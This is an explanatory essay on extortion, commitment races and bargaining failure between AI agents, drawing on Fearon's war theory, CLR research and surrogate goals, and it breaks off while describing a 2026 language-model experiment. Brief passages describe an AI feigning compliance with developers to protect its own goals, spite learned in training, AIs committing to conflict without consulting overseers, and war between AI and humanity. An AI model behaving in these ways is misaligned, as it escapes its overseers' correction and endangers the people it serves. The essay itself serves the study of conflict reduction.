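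A developer could train an AI to recognise attempts to exploit it. But extortionists would then have a reason to look for threats that the AI mistakes for ordinary offers, and a cautious AI might refuse many ordinary offers too. Laws are also a problem for an AI that refuses every threat, because governments enforce them partly by threatening people with fines and prison. Such an AI can still pay taxes it regards as fair, but it may conclude that it should never pay taxes it regards as unfair.

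### When the threatener misjudges the target

Unless Alice can predict Bob perfectly, she will sometimes expect him to pay when he will refuse. If she is committed to pressing the button, Bob then loses ten times what she demanded.

Refusing is therefore better for him only if it prevents more than nine in ten of the threats he would have received as a payer. Giving in to ten threats in a year would cost him $10,000. If his policy of refusal prevents nine of them, the remaining one also costs him $10,000, so he breaks even. If the harm were a hundred times the demand, refusal would have to prevent more than 99 in 100. The larger the harm is relative to the demand, the more tempting it is to give in, and the larger the share of threats that refusal has to prevent.

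Bob can lower this threshold by paying at random, as in Yudkowsky's rule. If he pays one time in three, each threat costs him $7,000 on average, so he comes out ahead if his policy prevents more than six in seven threats. However, this policy only just removes Alice's profit. If she thinks he refuses 60% of the time when he refuses 67%, she will make the threat. If he always refuses, she can misjudge him by much more and still be deterred.

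For an altruistic Bob, mistakes are harder to accept, because other people or minds who didn't choose his policy suffer when Alice carries out the threat. He may still be right to refuse if giving in would lead to many more threats, but he needs good evidence that the policy deters them. Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as open questions how far a commitment not to give in can counter extortion, and how agents with different decision theories would behave as threateners and as targets.

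### Threats between agents that never meet

Some people worry about "acausal" extortion, in which the agents never communicate and only predict or simulate each other. For example, Bob might worry that a distant or future AI is predicting him and will punish simulated copies of him unless he does what it wants. Refusing is easier to defend here than it is with an ordinary threat. No message arrives and no one has visibly committed to anything, so the threatener can influence Bob only if he imagines the threat and decides to act on it. If it predicts that he won't, punishing him would use resources and gain it nothing. He also has very little idea which such agents exist or what they would want, and helping one might antagonise another. The possible threats may not cancel out exactly, because he may think some demands are more likely than others. But giving in to the most likely one would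 also give other agents a reason to threaten him, and he has far less evidence that the threat is real than when Alice is standing beside a button.

### Which beliefs to start from

Whether an updateless agent refuses threats depends on its prior, the beliefs it started with. If Bob initially believes that refusing would prevent 95% of the threats he would otherwise receive, he should refuse. If he initially believes it would prevent only 80%, he should pay, because refusing is better for him only if it prevents more than 90%. Updateless decision theory alone doesn't determine which of these priors he should have.

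Two agents can both follow updateless decision theory and still end up with an executed threat. Suppose Alice initially believes that 30% of targets refuse, so a policy of threatening everyone looks profitable. She may stick to that policy, and carry out her threat against Bob, even after learning that he will refuse.

Soto argues that this comes from a basic trade-off. An agent that adapts to what it learns about others gives them a reason to commit first, while one that doesn't is stuck with a policy it chose when it knew less. Functional decision theory doesn't remove the trade-off, because an agent that uses it still needs beliefs about how its decision procedure affects other agents. If it believes committing early is better, it can still end up in a commitment race.

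Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argued that an agent can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn. But he argued that it must decide in advance which facts may change its behaviour, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. They may then choose policies that clash, as agents with different ideas of fairness do.

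An agent might reduce the problem by staying flexible about the kinds of information that are nearly always safe to use. Researchers have also proposed "open-minded" updatelessness, which is meant to handle possibilities the agent hadn't thought of when it formed its prior. Soto thinks such work helps identify which partial commitments are sensible but doesn't remove the trade-off, though others dispute this. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that commitment races could push early AGIs to become updateless as soon as possible, and so to adopt a version that handles new possibilities badly.

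It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who stake everything on the bet with the highest average return and often go broke before more careful gamblers do. An agent that keeps adapting avoids the worst conflicts, but others may gradually take its resources by committing first.

Soto thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. He accepts that it is usually sensible to expect a superintelligence to solve problems we can't, but he thinks avoiding conflict may be an exception, because smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. He compares this to Go, where an AI that becomes more capable can beat humans more easily but not a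 copy of itself, since the copy has improved as well.

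## The case that capable agents would settle

Soto doubts that smarter agents will avoid conflict, but it is an old puzzle why capable agents would fight at all. Fighting uses up resources, so for any fight there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred, and capable agents ought to find it. Political scientists have mostly studied this puzzle in the case of war. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation has to show both why a rational leader might find war attractive and what stopped the two sides from making a deal beforehand.

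### Why a deal should exist

In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. They can also go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

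*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes are often the real obstacle to a settlement, because the parties can pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and in principle the two candidates could have taken turns on the throne.

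Alice and Bob also have plenty of room for a deal, but the deal would be for Bob to pay. So even if capable agents always settle, it only follows that they rarely carry out threats, and they might still make many of them.

### What can prevent a deal

Fearon found two convincing explanations for war between rational states. They may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, and two further posts from 2022 applied this work to AI. The second post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds miscoordination as a third cause. It claims that, apart from a few implausible cases, only these three causes can lead agents who maximise expected utility to an outcome they would all rather avoid. Conflict can also happen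 because at least one side doesn't see itself as worse off for it, for example because it is spiteful.

Private information can make both sides too optimistic to settle. If each side in Fearon's example is sure it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't. That side could share what it knows, but a weak army also gains by claiming to be strong, so the claim proves little. Bob has the same problem if he really will never pay, because a Bob who would pay also wants Alice to believe that he never will.

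The inability to commit can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose two AIs are contesting resources worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Today the older AI would win 60% of the time, so fighting is worth 40 to it. By next year the newer AI will have grown so much that it would win 90% of the time, and fighting will be worth 70 to it. Today both would prefer a permanent split of 50 each to a war. But next year the newer AI would rather fight than leave its rival more than 30. The older AI can foresee this, so it attacks now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it. Fearon argues that such wars happen because the rising side can't bind itself to be generous later, and that the shift in power wouldn't cause them by itself.

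The main example of miscoordination is a commitment race that ends in incompatible demands.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When uncertainty makes war unavoidable

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), asked whether a better way of negotiating could remove the danger that private information creates. Their method covers every bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight. When the sides know what war would cost but are unsure of each other's strength, a procedure that always avoids war exists only if the costs are high enough. As the Effective Altruism Foundation explains in its agenda, the settlement has to give each side's strongest possible type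 as much as it would expect from a war.

Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time, and countries of equal strength each win half the time. A strong country that doesn't know how strong its opponent is therefore expects to win 70% of the time. If war costs each side 10, fighting is worth 60 to the strong country.

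A procedure that always avoids war must give strong and weak countries the same amount on average, because otherwise the weak ones would pretend to be strong. A strong country needs at least 60 to accept peace, so each side must get at least 60 whatever its type. There is only 100 to share, so no way of negotiating can remove all risk of war. If war costs each side 20 instead, a strong country needs only 50, and they can always avoid war by splitting the prize equally.

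Uncertainty about how much the other side would suffer in a war is less dangerous. If both countries know that they are equally likely to win, an equal split is still better for both than war.

According to the agenda, this analysis assumes that the two sides start from the same beliefs about each other's strength and agree on how strength translates into a chance of winning. If they don't, they first have to bargain over these points. They could defer to a third party, but then they would have to agree on whom to trust.

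### Replacing the war with a simulation

AIs may be much better than people at revealing private information and binding themselves to agreements, which Clifton gives as a reason to be optimistic about them. Two AIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves. They could also make a "value handshake" by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two countries that dispute a territory and both trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 100, the first country wins 60% of the simulated wars, and each country would lose 20 by fighting a real war. If they fight, the first country gets 60 − 20 = 40 on average and the second gets 40 − 20 = 20. If they instead run the simulator once more and give the territory to the winner of that run, they get 60 and 40 on average, because neither loses the 20 from fighting.

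The loser of the draw still has a reason to fight, because it has nothing and a war would be worth 40 or 20 to it. To prevent this, each country could leave a deposit of a little over 40, which it forfeits if it loses the draw and fights. If they can divide the territory 60 to 40, however, they don't need a draw or a deposit, because each gets more than it could expect from a war. An indivisible prize therefore causes a war only if the loser of a draw can't be held to the result, which helps explain why Powell (2006) regards disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems.

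The simulator also needs accurate information about both armies, which neither side may want to hand over.

### Revealing only what the deal requires

Sometimes agents' ability to prove their strength is enough to reveal how strong each one is. The strongest agents prove their strength, so everyone infers that those who stay silent are weaker. The strongest of the silent agents then want to prove their strength too, and so on until only the weakest have nothing to gain by doing so.

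This can fail if the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prove its army is strong by letting in inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. Guessing would lose it 2.5 on average, so it will attack only if it knows which place is weak. The strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and if its rival thinks it is probably weak, they end up at war.

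DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a device that discloses its information only if the other side's device does the same and both are committed to a particular settlement. If one side submits anything else, the other tells it nothing and punishes it. They prove that, with such devices, any achievable outcome, including any settlement that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as it could get while being punished. The country with the weak point can then reveal it safely, because its rival has already committed not to attack there.

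Two programs that each simulate the other to check whether it will disclose could go on simulating each other forever. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise do what it finds the other program doing. The programs share a source of randomness so that they cooperate unconditionally at the same time. The simulations are then sure to end, but a program that cheats can gain slightly when the other cooperates unconditionally.

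An AI that shares its code may also give away its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the AIs put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what they have agreed to disclose, and if one tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

They say that today's AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. Developers might also have to coordinate, since AIs trained separately by different companies may not be able to understand each other's commitments. As in other program games, the AIs also still have to settle on the same outcome out of many.

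### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton sees three reasons why AIs might fail to use such methods. One is that an AI may not have time to make itself transparent. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance after spending six months redesigning itself so that its rival can read it. If it then settles for a share that matches its chance of winning, it gets 40%. It could get the same on average by fighting today, and more if it stays opaque and the rival settles anyway. Clifton thinks this pressure is most plausible early on, when several AIs are developing at once.

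Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build successors or examine each other's inner workings. In that case, they may be little better than people at solving these problems.

The third reason could affect even very advanced AIs. A huge AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others could only discover it by running computationally demanding simulations of the civilisation. It may also be hard to verify that the civilisation has disclosed the truth.

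None of the methods for disclosure and commitment cures miscoordination. However credible the agents' commitments are, they sometimes have to make them without knowing what others have committed to. Clifton suggests adding fallbacks, so that if two commitments clash, the agents try a second bargaining procedure, and if their commitments about *that* clash, a third. (Safe Pareto improvements, the subject of a later section, are a more developed fallback.)

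This case applies to agents that choose rationally by their own values. The Effective Altruism Foundation isn't confident that AIs will bargain peacefully by default, because people may dictate how they bargain, and training could give them humanlike habits. Training an AI to bargain for itself doesn't guarantee agreement either. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with people less often than one that imitated human negotiators.

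### Spite and other conflict-prone preferences

An agent that wants the other side to lose is less averse to conflict, so its threats can be credible without a commitment, like those of a vengeful Alice. Spite also narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept. In the territorial dispute, both countries prefer peace if the first gets between 40 and 80. Suppose each now counts a loss of 2 to the other as equal to a gain of 1 for itself. The first country then needs at least 53 and the second at least 33, so the range shrinks from 40 points to about 13. They can still make a deal, but a fairly small misjudgement of each other's strength could now prevent it.

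Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to see no downside at all in conflict. One extreme case would be a purely spiteful agent, which only wants to minimise another's welfare. Another would be an agent so unforgiving that it would rather punish others forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents who prefer different settlements would behave as if they had committed to incompatible demands, though neither had chosen to. Milder preferences, such as a taste for risk, can also make conflict more likely.

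An AI could acquire spite in training if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Suppose an agent can give up 5 points to make its opponent lose 10. Doing so lowers its own score but gains it 5 points on its opponent. If the developer keeps whichever of the two scores higher, agents that make this trade will tend to survive. Evolutionary theorists have proposed that spite in animals can arise in a similar way.

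Aggressive preferences could also come from human data. People are sometimes more aggressive in a dispute than they would endorse on reflection, and an AI that learns their preferences from their behaviour may take the aggression to be part of what they want. Clifton suggests finding and removing the training environments that reward such preferences, and developing tests to expose them. A developer may be reluctant to do so if it makes the AI less competitive.

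### Why a little more credibility can make things worse

Clifton warns that even if perfect disclosure and commitment would prevent many conflicts, making AIs somewhat better at both could backfire, because agents whose threats are more credible may commit to carrying them out more often.

Suppose Alice can commit to pressing the button if Bob refuses to pay, but Bob has only some chance of noticing the commitment. He pays if he notices, and otherwise he refuses and she presses the button. When he notices less than a third of the time, Alice would lose money by threatening him, so she doesn't. Once his chance of noticing passes one third, she starts making threats, and at first she has to carry out nearly two thirds of them, for an average combined loss of almost $7,000 per threat. This loss shrinks as Bob gets better at noticing, but it reaches zero only when he always notices. Even then,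 he loses $1,000 per threat.

Whether developers should try to make AIs more credible depends on how credible they can make them and what the AIs can commit to. A tool that helps an AI commit to promises but not to threats would avoid making extortion easier.

### A dominant power, or a law against binding threats

Human law already works a little like such a tool. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible, but that the law typically doesn't let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be locked up if they don't carry it out. A court will enforce Bob's promise to repay a loan but not Alice's promise to ruin him. The foundation also asks how different society would be if people could commit to anything they liked, and nobody seems to know.

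A similar rule for AIs would be harder to enforce. An AI that can rewrite its goals or use a smart contract doesn't need a court to bind itself to a threat, so the law would have to stop developers from building systems that can do this, and inspectors would have to be able to detect them. There are precedents for mutual inspection, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to monitor military activity. The rule would also prevent Bob from binding himself to retaliate, so governments that rely on deterrence would probably want an exemption.

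One dominant power could enforce both kinds of rule. For example, it could hold the newer AI to its promise of 50, so the older one would have no reason to attack. But the agenda says only that conflict becomes less likely *after* an actor becomes dominant. While that actor is still gaining power, its rivals face the kind of shift in power that can make it rational to attack early.

An outside party can sometimes help without dominating anyone. Fey and Ramsay show that a subsidy from a third country or an international organisation can bring about peace where the parties would otherwise face some risk of war. In the example where war cost each country 10, each needed 60 to settle, but there was only 100 to share. If an outsider contributes 20 on condition that they settle, both can have 60.

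### AIs that do what their overseers want

Solving intent alignment, which means building AIs that try to do what their overseers want, might prevent most of this conflict, since most people don't want a catastrophic war and an AI that cares what they want should check with them before starting one. But Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the third post in the series by Clifton and his co-authors, argues that alignment might not be enough.

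The post is about conflict that the overseer would not have endorsed on reflection at the time they deployed the AI. The time of deployment matters because an overseer may approve something in a crisis that they would have rejected earlier. If overseers do want the conflict, the problem lies with them. An aligned AI would end up in such a conflict only if it either lacked some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstood what its overseer wants, and consulting the overseer also failed to prevent the disaster.

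Suppose Bob has an aligned AI, and Alice's AI gives it one minute to hand over $1,000. Bob's AI may not have time to ask him. If it does, he may say that he never gives in to threats, even though he hasn't thought about what happens if Alice's AI has committed itself too. Bob's AI needs to know not only how bad he thinks it would be to lose $10,000, but also how he would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem, which he may never have considered.

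Aligned AIs might be able to do the research on avoiding conflict themselves, much faster than people can. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that researchers should give low priority to questions that can wait. But an early AI could lock in a bad commitment before anyone asks it for help. The Center therefore recommends working out how to use aligned AIs safely on such problems, and writing a manual for overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or prevent.

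If alignment fails, it will probably be hard to teach an AI a subtle approach to bargaining, but developers may still be able to make it less spiteful, perhaps without predicting what it will end up wanting. Suppose two AIs each guard a vault, and their overseers keep whichever earns the higher reward. Each gains by lowering the other's reward, so it may learn to want to harm the other, whatever else it comes to value. Developers can remove that pressure by not making the AIs compete. This only works early in training, before the AI has learned to act as its developers want in order to protect its own goals.

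### War between AI and humanity

The same explanations apply if one side is human. Goldstein (2024) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that private information and commitment problems are especially likely between people and AGIs. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. An AI's abilities could increase suddenly, which makes long-term promises hard to believe. People and AIs may also lack focal points, the obvious lines that help human enemies limit their wars.

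Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, making AIs more similar to humans, and letting them take part in democratic politics. The cap deals most directly with the danger of a preventive war, because a side that isn't about to be overtaken has less reason to attack now. Making AIs more similar to humans might help each side predict the other, but humans can be spiteful and unforgiving, so developers would have to choose the similarities carefully.

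## Surrogate goals: a harmless target for threats

Even capable agents will sometimes misjudge each other, and then Alice may press her button. Surrogate goals are a way to make that outcome harmless. Bob gives his AI agent an extra goal that he himself doesn't care about, hoping that extortionists will target it instead of what he values. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

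Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that worries about death threats. The agent changes its goals so that it also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter to exist. Extortionists can then threaten to make such a sphere, and the agent may still pay to stop them. But if it refuses and they carry out the threat, they make a sphere and nobody dies.

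### What changes for Alice and Bob

Alice's own money is a convenient surrogate. Bob puts an AI agent in charge of his finances and has it treat Alice burning $500 exactly as it treats the loss of his $10,000. Alice can then demand $1,000 and threaten to burn $500 if she doesn't get it. Burning the money costs her as much as pressing the button, and the agent is just as likely to give in.

If the agent refuses 30% of the time, she still expects to gain $550. Bob's expected loss falls from $3,700 to $700, because he loses nothing when she carries out the threat. Together they now lose $150 on average instead of $3,150.

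An altruistic Bob has even more to gain. If Alice would otherwise have spent the $500 on making 500 digital minds suffer, she now burns the money instead each time he refuses.

But Bob still pays Alice $1,000 seven times out of ten, and the money may make her more dangerous. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't solve this part of the problem, but they can be combined with other defences. They also work only against threats that Alice makes purely for leverage. If she hates Bob or competes with him, she gains something from ruining him that she can't get by burning her own money.

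Baumann doubts that people could easily change their own goals like this, and has advanced AI systems in mind. (He does wonder whether anger over burned flags or holy books works in a similar way.)

Baumann also describes a more ambitious version, in which carrying out the threat does some good. Bob's agent could treat a $500 donation from Alice to a children's hospital as a catastrophe, so that she threatens to donate. The agent should object only to donations made to carry out a threat, because otherwise it would try to stop all such donations. He thinks this version is especially brittle.

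### Making the surrogate the better target

If burning money and pressing the button are equally good for Alice, she has no reason to choose the harmless threat. Bob can give her one by making his agent react as strongly to a threat to burn $495 as to a threat to press the button. She then makes about $1.50 more on average by threatening to burn money. He could instead have the agent refuse more often when she threatens his $10,000, but this is risky if she doesn't know about or understand the surrogate. A refusal rate of 40% would raise his average loss from a button threat from $3,700 to $4,600.

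But he shouldn't make the surrogate much more attractive than the original target. Suppose 75% of agents refuse, so Alice would lose money by threatening to press the button. If they reacted just as strongly to her burning $100, she would gain $175 on average by threatening that, and Bob would lose an average of $250 to threats she would not otherwise make.

If the surrogate is less attractive to threaten than Bob's original goal, Alice might punish him for adopting it, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann points out that Alice would target Bob's money, because that is what he cares about when he decides whether to adopt the surrogate. Baumann therefore wants surrogates to be as close to "threatener-neutral" as possible, so that Alice gains neither more nor less from extortion than before.

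This is difficult because circumstances change. For example, a new mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation. Bob's agent could care about Alice burning whatever the real threat would have cost her to carry out, but it would then need to know that cost.

Alice could also threaten to burn $500 *and* press the button if she wanted to make the largest threat she could, even if the agent cared more about the burning. Baumann recommends a surrogate with no upper limit. If the agent minds $1,000 burning twice as much as $500, Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to burn more, without involving Bob's money. The surrogate should also be something she can threaten separately from the original goal. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate for someone who fears death threats, because one threat would target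 both goals.

The new goal shouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work, either. Nobody makes platinum spheres of that exact size by accident, so the agent can normally ignore them. But people do burn money for other reasons, such as art, and Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend effort stopping them. The agent could care only about burning that carries out a threat, but then it has to tell threats from trades, which brings back the baseline problem.

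### Convincing Alice

Alice will threaten the surrogate only if she believes that Bob cares about it. If she wrongly thinks he is pretending, she will threaten to press the button as before, and Bob will be no worse off than he would have been without a surrogate.

Even a little doubt makes the surrogate much less attractive. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is pretending and will ignore any threat to burn money, she expects it to refuse 37% of the time instead of 30%. To do as well as with the button, she would need to get the same reaction by burning about $216 instead of $500.

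Once the agent cares about burning money, it has a reason to keep quiet about it, because people can't exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. A developer could also build an AI with the surrogate goal from the start.

An agent's behaviour is poor evidence that it has a surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually infer an agent's goals from what it does. Bob's agent checks his accounts and pays for security, so it clearly cares about his money. But if the surrogate works as intended, the agent does nothing about burning money until someone makes a threat, so before then Alice has no sign that it cares. The agent could waste some resources on preventing fires to convince her, but letting her inspect its goals would be better. Inspection, like the checking of other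 commitments, depends on verification methods that don't exist yet for language models.

### Giving in without caring

Instead of adopting a new goal, Bob's agent can follow a policy with a more general property that CLR calls concession equivalence. A policy has this property if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against what its principal values. The two threats can differ in cost to the threatener. If the ratio of the costs is 1.01, Alice gets the same response by threatening to burn $495 as by threatening to press her $500 button. CLR suggests that a higher ratio could compensate a threatener for the risk that the policy isn't genuine.

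A concession-equivalent agent responds to Alice's threat to burn money as it would have responded if she had threatened Bob's $10,000. It need not mind if money burns, so it has no reason to try to prevent this when nobody is making a threat. But once Alice has made her threat, the agent knows that refusing would not harm Bob, and it will refuse if it simply does what is best for him at that point. It therefore has to be committed to the policy, just as Alice has to be committed to pressing the button. An agent that hates burning money would want to pay her without such a commitment. CLR is looking into whether a change of goals would also be easier for others to verify than a policy based on a hypothetical threat.

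If everything else stays the same, either method is approximately a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed this concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* as a generalization of surrogate goals.

### When Bob doesn't know Alice's costs

The example so far assumes Bob knows that pressing the button costs Alice $500. But she may know things he doesn't, such as how her friends or the police would react. If pressing it would cost her only $300, she won't threaten to burn $495 instead. To be safe, Bob can offer a surrogate that costs her less, but that makes extortion more profitable.

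Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled this trade-off. In his model, only Alice knows what each threat would cost her to carry out, and she makes the cheaper one. Bob's gain from having a surrogate is

*p* × *T* × (the chance that the surrogate is cheaper for her),

where *p* is the probability that she carries out a threat and *T* is the harm he would suffer from the original one.

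The surrogate also weakens Bob's bargaining position. Baumann assumes that Bob and Alice settle as in Nash's bargaining model, so he pays *α*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *C* is the cost to Alice of carrying out the threat and *α* is the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. Each dollar the surrogate takes off *C* raises Bob's payment by up to 50 cents.

Baumann's example uses bell curves for the two costs. The table converts it into dollars, with a standard deviation of $100 for each cost, *p* = 0.3, *T* = $10,000 and *α* = 1:

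| How much cheaper the surrogate is on average | Chance that Alice threatens it | Bob's gain from avoided harm | Increase in his average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,500 | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $2,280 | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $2,760 | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $2,950 | $150 |

With these numbers, the surrogate saves Bob more than it costs him, but its value depends on how often Alice carries out threats. If she carried out only one in a thousand, a surrogate that cost her the same on average would save him about $5 and cost him $28. Baumann concludes that surrogates may not always be worth adopting, but plausibly are when the threatened harm is very large. Threats of astronomical suffering would be the clearest case.

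### Several targets with overlapping values

Other people may care about the same things as Bob. Say ten altruists all want to protect the same digital minds, and each adopts a different surrogate. Alice can put pressure on all ten by spending $500 on making minds suffer, but threatening all ten surrogates would cost her $5,000, so she will probably keep threatening the minds.

They could all adopt the same surrogate, but if they agree only partly, someone who cares a little about the minds might have to deal with threats meant for someone who cares a lot. Baumann proposes that everyone use the same rule for choosing surrogates, so that people with similar goals get similar surrogates and people with different goals get different ones. He doesn't know how they would agree on a rule, since the choice of surrogates is so arbitrary. They may also want to cheat, because an unusual surrogate might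 attract fewer threats, or because a common one might have enough powerful supporters to get threats against it banned.

### Surrogates for surrogates

Yudkowsky raised the idea while discussing how to keep an AI from ever maximising the opposite of what people value, and he concluded that it fails. Once Bob's agent hates seeing Alice burn money, it has the same problem Bob had. It might protect its new goal by adopting another surrogate, such as preventing her from shredding newspapers. Or it might stop caring about burning, so that nobody can use the goal against it. If Alice expects this, she has no reason to take the surrogate seriously.

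Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. He admitted that this may not be satisfactory and that it isn't clear how to implement it. Making the agent unable to change its goals could be a mistake, because it may later discover a good reason to change them. But he didn't think the problem was insurmountable. An agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals. If the best policy for protecting Bob's money is to take threats of burning seriously, the agent keeps following that policy.

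### Whether Bob would become bolder

The researcher Vojtech Kovařík has raised a different objection. Surrogates work as intended only if people keep taking conflict as seriously as before, and they have less reason to once conflict is harmless.

He illustrates this with a caravan and some bandits. The caravan promises to react to unarmed bandits as it would to armed ones, so the bandits can leave their weapons at home. It earns 3 if it gives in to armed bandits and loses 2 if it resists them. Against unarmed bandits, it earns 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. A merchant who sends out many caravans will therefore want them all to resist if more than half of the bandits come unarmed. The caravans can still keep their promise to treat both kinds alike, but they now treat both differently than before.

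If merchants try different caravans and keep the ones that earn the most, the caravans will gradually become more aggressive, even if nobody plans it. The bandits may anticipate this and bring their weapons after all.

The same thing could happen to Bob. Say he expects Alice to burn money, so he chooses an agent that refuses 60% of the time instead of 30%. Alice expects him to do something like this and decides to ignore surrogates. Threatening to press the button still earns her $100 on average, but Bob now expects to lose $6,400, more than the $3,700 he would have lost if nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

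Oesterheld agreed that this matters, and said that he and Baumann had been aware of it. If he planned to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years, it would be a problem if he made lots of decisions differently in the meantime because he knew it would have a surrogate goal. But he thought there were plausible cases in which the problem doesn't arise. An agent that changes its goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it has no reason to become bolder. (For the same reason, CLR thinks agents arguably have to adopt surrogate goals before they make other bargaining commitments.)

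Oesterheld also gave an example in which two parties send lawyers to negotiate, and sign a contract to pay them as if the harmless outcomes were as bad as the harmful ones. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind the harmless outcomes. One client might even beg his lawyer never to give in, but the contract gives the lawyer a reason to ignore him. The client could hire a more aggressive lawyer instead, though Oesterheld doubted that it would be easy to tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovařík suspected that people are better at judging this than they realise.

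Another participant in the discussion thought the caravan should make a stronger promise. It should work out what it would do if all bandits were armed, and then do it. Bandits could come unarmed to caravans known to keep this promise and armed to the rest, so honest caravans would do better than their competitors. Kovařík agreed this would work, but he had no idea how a caravan could make such a promise. Once surrogates are in use, it is hard to say what anyone would have done in a world without them, let alone prove it. He thought the promise would be more realistic for advanced AIs.

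Kovařík expects surrogate goals to help in some settings and fail in others.

 

### Testing the idea on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models react to threats of burning money the same way they react to ordinary threats. The researchers believe this is the first experiment on surrogate goals.

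The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model chooses whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it does.

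The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial for such a model, because it already reacts the same way to ordinary threats and to threats against the surrogate. Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as frequently as with ordinary threats. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in training data. Someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has a reason to think the other person would mind.

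The researchers wrote their prompts to correct for both problems. They told the models that giving in is sometimes rational, that they should always give in to highly effective threats, and that they should never give in to threats that wouldn't harm the user. They added examples of each kind.

They then compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
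- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the matching ordinary threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate context.

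The separate contexts matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the third step, the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it would have to a real one. This is a form of concession equivalence, since no part of the system has to care about burning money.

### How closely the responses matched

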